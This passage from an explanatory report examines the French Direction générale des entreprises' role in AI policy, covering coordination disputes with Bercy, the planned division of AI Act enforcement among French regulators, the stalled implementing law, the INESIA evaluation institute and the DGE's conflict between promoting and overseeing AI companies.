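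The decree does not appear to take anything from the DGE. According to SFEIR, it repeals the part of a 2019 decree that organised DINUM and adds the new power to that same decree, whereas the DGE's responsibilities come from the decree of 2009. Ariane and the DGE could still disagree about purchasing, because Ariane's tasks include the state's policy on buying digital technology and the DGE wants French AI companies to win more customers. If Ariane builds a shared tool itself, those companies could have less to sell to the state.

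### Whether coordination should stay at Bercy

Neither new body coordinates national AI policy, so the disagreement over who should coordinate it remains. Members of parliament have used the Court's findings to press the government. In July 2026 Valentin contrasted those findings with the €109 billion of investment the government had announced. The Sénat's opinion on the 2026 budget for the Prime Minister's services judged that AI policy still fell short of the country's strategic needs and called for existing initiatives to be expanded.

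Another Senate report lends some support to Bercy. *L'entreprise « 5.0 »*, by the senators Michallet and Garnier, studies AI in companies and treats it as above all a question of each business's competitiveness. If that is right, the Economy Ministry is a natural home for AI policy. It already has the digital minister and the DGE's electronics and cloud teams.

The strategy was already complicated when the first coordinator worked under the Prime Minister, which is also some reason to doubt that a move would help. In both places, the coordinator has lacked a budget and the power to overrule a ministry.

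The case for moving the coordinator's role is stronger if AI policy covers more than business policy, as the spending suggests. Research and higher education received most of the second phase's budget, and the largest recent training plan came from the Labour Ministry. A coordinator inside a Bercy directorate is poorly placed to settle a disagreement between those ministries and his own.

The proposed secretariat would solve this problem, but it would also take control of AI money away from the SGPI. The DGE has less to lose, because it never held the budget. Any resistance may therefore come as much from the Prime Minister's own services as from Bercy.

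## What the DGE does on the AI Act and INESIA

The DGE influences France's decisions about which AI rules to seek in Brussels and which French authorities should apply them. It also helps steer INESIA, the institute that evaluates AI models for the state. The DGE has no power to inspect AI systems or fine the companies that sell them, and the government does not plan to give it any.

### What the AI Act requires of France

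The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some uses, such as most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems, for example in transport or surgery, are legal but must meet safety requirements. For chatbots and AI-generated images, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The Ministère de l'Économie's August 2026 public guide, *Règlement européen sur l'IA*, presents these rules as both protecting citizens and favouring innovation.

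The AI Act binds companies directly, without a French law, but member states have to do most of the enforcement. By 2 August 2025, each state had to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale and can have them corrected or withdrawn. Each state also had to designate at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. One of the market surveillance authorities must act as the single point of contact for the public and for other countries.

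Each state also sets penalties within the Act's limits and sends one representative to the European AI Board, which advises the European Commission and tries to keep enforcement consistent. The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

### Preparing the French position

Because the DGE is responsible for the digital economy, it is the natural directorate to draft Bercy's position on a law like the AI Act. The Secrétariat général des affaires européennes, a service of the Prime Minister, then gathers the ministries' views and instructs the French negotiators. Matignon settles any disputes.

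France's best-known intervention came late in the AI Act negotiations, in November 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules with penalties. This would have helped young European developers such as Mistral AI in Paris. The final Act included binding rules for these models, so the three governments got only part of what they wanted. How much of the French position came from the DGE is not public, but the DGE probably had a large part in it because it supports AI companies.

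### Who would enforce the Act in France

The government chose to divide enforcement among existing regulators rather than create a new one. Michallet and Garnier reproduce the plan from a February 2026 report by the Sénat's economic affairs committee.

| Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Banned uses involving personal data | CNIL, the data protection authority |
| Banned uses that manipulate or exploit people | Arcom, the broadcasting and online content regulator |
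| Banned uses that harm consumers | DGCCRF, Bercy's consumer and competition directorate |
| Duties to inform people and label AI content | The same three, divided in a similar way |
| High-risk AI in products that an authority already checks | That authority, such as the national frequencies agency for radio equipment |
| Other high-risk AI | The authority with the most relevant expertise |
| Technical support | A shared team built around PEReN and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency |
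| Operational coordination | DGCCRF |
| Strategic coordination | DGE |

Operational coordination means keeping the authorities' work consistent and sharing the DGCCRF's experience of checking products. The DGCCRF will probably also be the single point of contact, because the Act reserves that role for a market surveillance authority and the DGE would not be one.

The DGE's strategic coordination consists of keeping in touch with businesses, aligning enforcement with the rest of French AI policy, and working with other countries through the European AI Board. Working through the Board gives the DGE a say in how Europe interprets the Act, although the Board is mainly advisory. In France, the DGE can explain the rules to companies and pass their complaints on to the regulators. But its interpretation does not bind the regulators, so the CNIL could still fine a company that follows the DGE's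 advice.

### The missing French law

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the European deadline, France still had no law giving these authorities their powers. The government had put the designations in article 24 of a bill adapting French law to a wide range of European rules. The Sénat passed the bill on 18 February 2026 under an accelerated procedure, but it stalled in the Assemblée nationale.

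On 25 November the Minister of the Economy presented another such bill to the Council of Ministers, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported on 3 December that it has 52 articles on subjects including AI, foreign investment and environmental crime. The first bill had still not passed by then. The new bill may be meant to replace the stalled AI provisions or to add to them. Either way, the DGE can do little to speed it up, since the government and parliament control the timetable.

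The delay matters because part of the Act already applies. The bans took effect in February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since that date. Developers also have to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, though products already on sale got a few extra months.

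The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them. The common technical standards that companies were going to use to show compliance were late. A report by the Sénat describes hurried negotiations to change the dates in time. The amending law came into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law also added bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

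The postponement makes the missing law less urgent for the sector regulators, whose main task under the Act is to supervise high-risk systems. The gap is more serious for the CNIL, Arcom and the DGCCRF, which are supposed to enforce rules that already apply. They can still use their existing powers in some cases, such as when a chatbot misuses personal data (the CNIL) or a seller misleads consumers (the DGCCRF). But for now, French regulators can do little about a company whose only breach is failing to label a deepfake.

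### Is the French system too complicated?

Michallet and Garnier call French AI regulation "particularly complex" and write that the plan leaves them perplexed, especially because parliament had not settled the designations. The government defends the plan by arguing that a company should keep the regulator it already has. A manufacturer of radio equipment, for instance, would deal with the frequencies agency about AI as it does about everything else. That agency already knows the products, while a new AI regulator would have to learn about them.

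This is a good argument for companies that make one kind of regulated product, but a much weaker one for a start-up that sells a general AI assistant. If the assistant collects personal data, manipulates users and misleads customers, three authorities could have jurisdiction, and the start-up may never have dealt with any of them. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, which gives such companies a more obvious place to go, although it also relies on sector regulators for some products.

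The Conseil de l'Union européenne (2026) and the European Parliament saw a similar risk, and stress in the final text of the amending law that the supervision of AI should not overlap with sectoral and national laws. The success of the French plan therefore depends a lot on coordination, which is assigned to the DGCCRF and the DGE. The DGCCRF and the DGE would have no authority over the CNIL or Arcom, which are independent by law, so they could not impose a solution if those two disagreed about a case.

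### INESIA: an institute made of other institutes

The government announced INESIA at the end of January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The DGE, acting for the Economy Ministry, steers it with the SGDSN, the defence and national security service headed by Nicolas Roche, which acts for the Prime Minister. Of INESIA's four members, ANSSI contributes expertise in cybersecurity, Inria in research and the metrology laboratory LNE in product testing, while PEReN has experience analysing algorithms for regulators.

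The government set up INESIA as a federation of its members rather than a new legal entity, so the people who work on its projects remain employees of those members. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, employs its own researchers. INESIA probably has no substantial budget of its own either. The French arrangement was quick and cheap to set up, but INESIA's work has to compete with each member's own priorities.

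INESIA's work programme has three parts: studying AI risks to national security, supporting the regulators that apply the AI Act, and evaluating how well and how reliably AI models perform. The SGDSN is the obvious lead on national security. The DGE contributes most clearly to the regulatory work, where it can connect INESIA with regulators and with companies that might provide access to their models. But INESIA's four members do the technical work, and the DGE is not known to have its own evaluation laboratory.

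INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presents safety as a field where France hopes to have influence, although it is far behind the United States and China in building models. French experts had already tested models and AI agents with foreign AI safety institutes in 2025, so INESIA was more active than the delay suggests, but nearly two years is still a long time in a field that changes every few months.

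Some of the most relevant French research may also take place outside INESIA. In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria is a member of INESIA, so INESIA could use the results, but Inria's membership does not mean that the DGE and the SGDSN direct the programme.

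No French law requires a developer to submit a model to INESIA before release, and INESIA cannot order a company to withdraw one. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the company, the government or a regulator. In France, the effect of its findings will therefore depend on authorities that mostly do not yet have their powers under the AI Act.

### Promoting and overseeing the same industry

The DGE supports French AI companies and also helps to oversee them. It may therefore favour weak rules or play down bad test results to protect companies it has supported.

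No prominent critic seems to have made this objection against the DGE by name. Michallet and Garnier object to the system's complexity, not to the DGE's two roles. The closest criticism comes from CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit. When the European changes were still a proposal, CeSIA argued in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that they would weaken the protection of citizens and encourage further demands for looser rules. CeSIA was criticising the European proposal, but the DGE was working for simpler rules at the time. In November 2025 the DGE and its German counterpart organised a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, which produced a joint roadmap that included simpler regulation and support for European AI.

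The DGE holds that good rules help European companies. It lists a "balanced" regulatory framework among its digital priorities, alongside building French and European suppliers. In the 2025 activity report, Thomas Courbe writes that the DGE has argued for more demanding regulation to protect French companies from unfair competition, including from large online platforms that ignore European rules. A similar argument applies to AI. Careful European companies could gain if the AI Act makes customers trust AI products more and foreign competitors have to follow the same rules.

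The DGE has sometimes pushed for stricter rules, including the European guidelines of July 2025 on protecting children online, which ask platforms to limit addictive features and harmful content. This is evidence that the DGE does not oppose regulation as such. But the largest platforms are mostly American or Chinese, so strict rules for them place little burden on French companies. The 2023 proposal on foundation models is a better test because it would have burdened a French AI company, and the French government preferred the lighter option.

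The planned division of enforcement limits the conflict. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, and the DGE would not be one of them, so it could not close a CNIL investigation into a French start-up. The DGCCRF is less separate from the DGE because both are directorates under the Minister of the Economy. A minister who wanted to protect a company could influence the DGCCRF more easily than the CNIL or Arcom.

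The conflict is therefore more serious in negotiations over the rules than in decisions about individual companies. Having the DGE speak for France on the European AI Board makes some sense, because it knows the companies and the rest of AI policy. But the Board also discusses how strictly to interpret the Act, and the CNIL might well take a different view on that. There is a similar risk at INESIA, though the SGDSN's presence reduces it because national security officials have less reason to protect a company's sales. The simplest safeguard would be for INESIA to publish its test results in full, including bad results for French models.
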